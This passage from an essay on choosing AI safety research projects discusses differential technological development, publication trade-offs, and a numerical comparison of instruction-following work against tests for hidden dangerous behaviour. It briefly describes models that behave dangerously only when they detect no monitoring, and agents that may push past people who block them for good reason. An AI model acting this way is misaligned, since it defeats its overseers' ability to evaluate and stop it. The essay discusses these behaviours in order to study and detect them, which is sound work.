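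His point about unrestricted copies is stronger. Even a perfect alignment method protects people only from systems whose developers use it. An aligned superintelligence might help defend against the others, but defences such as vaccines and building codes have to reach all of society, which usually takes longer than discovering a threat.

### Which technologies come first, and what to publish

Hendrycks and Mazeika's test applies an older idea, differential technological development, to single research projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, because the order in which they arrive can matter a great deal. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, gives the example of long-range nuclear missiles, which would have posed a different threat if a working missile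 shield had come first. Nielsen wants to accelerate safety along with capabilities, which he calls "coceleration". He includes safety measures that are unrelated to the AI system itself and that no company would pay for.

Nielsen asks whether a project makes AI companies more powerful or builds up the rest of society, which leads to different choices from Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. They would give full credit to a method that made a company's chatbot better calibrated without making it smarter, while on Nielsen's view that method mostly helps the company. But he concedes that even work on defences will depend more and more on AI, and so will strengthen the companies too.

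Researchers can also limit spillover by not publishing. Anthropic said in its 2023 statement on safety that it generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress. Nielsen cut a section on specific pandemic viruses from the published version of his 2026 talk. All of the information was already public, but he saw no good reason to collect the details in one place.

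Withholding a result delays others only until someone else finds it. It also prevents outsiders from checking the work, and a safety method that one company keeps to itself protects only that company's customers. When a method also improves the product, it is hard to tell whether a company is withholding it out of caution or for commercial advantage. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper illustrates the trade-off, because it showed every competitor how to make models that behave better and are easier to sell.

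A team can publish only part of its safety research. It can announce that a failure exists and explain how to detect it, but leave out the instructions for producing it, or give the details only to the developers who need to fix it. A developer can also share research in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader in a race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a deal can hold without outside enforcement, but only in some circumstances.

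### Two projects compared

Suppose a small safety team has a year. It could train agents to follow long instructions more faithfully, or develop tests for dangerous behaviour that a model shows only when there are no signs of monitoring.

| | Better instruction following | Tests for hidden dangerous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Who else would do it | every company that sells agents, probably within months | a few safety teams and outside evaluators |
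| Effect on use | large and direct | small, unless passing the test speeds up a release |
| Safety added | fewer accidents from misunderstandings, but better obedience to harmful requests | none until a developer acts on the results |
| Need to publish | low, since companies can use it privately | high for the method, so that others can check it, but low for the exact test questions |

For example, suppose the instruction-following project lowers the failure rate by 10% and raises use by 20%. Total failures then rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If a company would have done the same work three months later, both this increase and the benefits to users last only three months. The project then does little harm or good, so the team has mostly wasted its year.

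If the tests let developers catch half of the severe failures before release, and the added confidence raises use by 5%, severe failures fall by almost half, to 52.5% of their previous level (0.5 × 1.05). Since few others are doing this work, the gain could last for years.

However, the tests can increase severe failures if people trust them too much. If the tests catch only 2% of severe failures but a pass raises use by 10%, severe failures rise by about 8% (0.98 × 1.1 = 1.078), as in the first project. This danger is realistic, because Anthropic attributed the timing of Fable 5's release partly to its confidence in its safeguards. A team that builds such a test should therefore plant dangerous behaviour in models, measure how often the test misses it, and publish that rate with the test.

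Under these assumptions, a safety team should usually choose the tests, mainly because companies will pay for better instruction following without the team's help. The choice is closer for parts of instruction following that customers rarely reward, such as teaching an agent to stop when someone has blocked its way for a good reason. Such training might make the agent finish fewer tasks, so companies may not do enough of it on their own.
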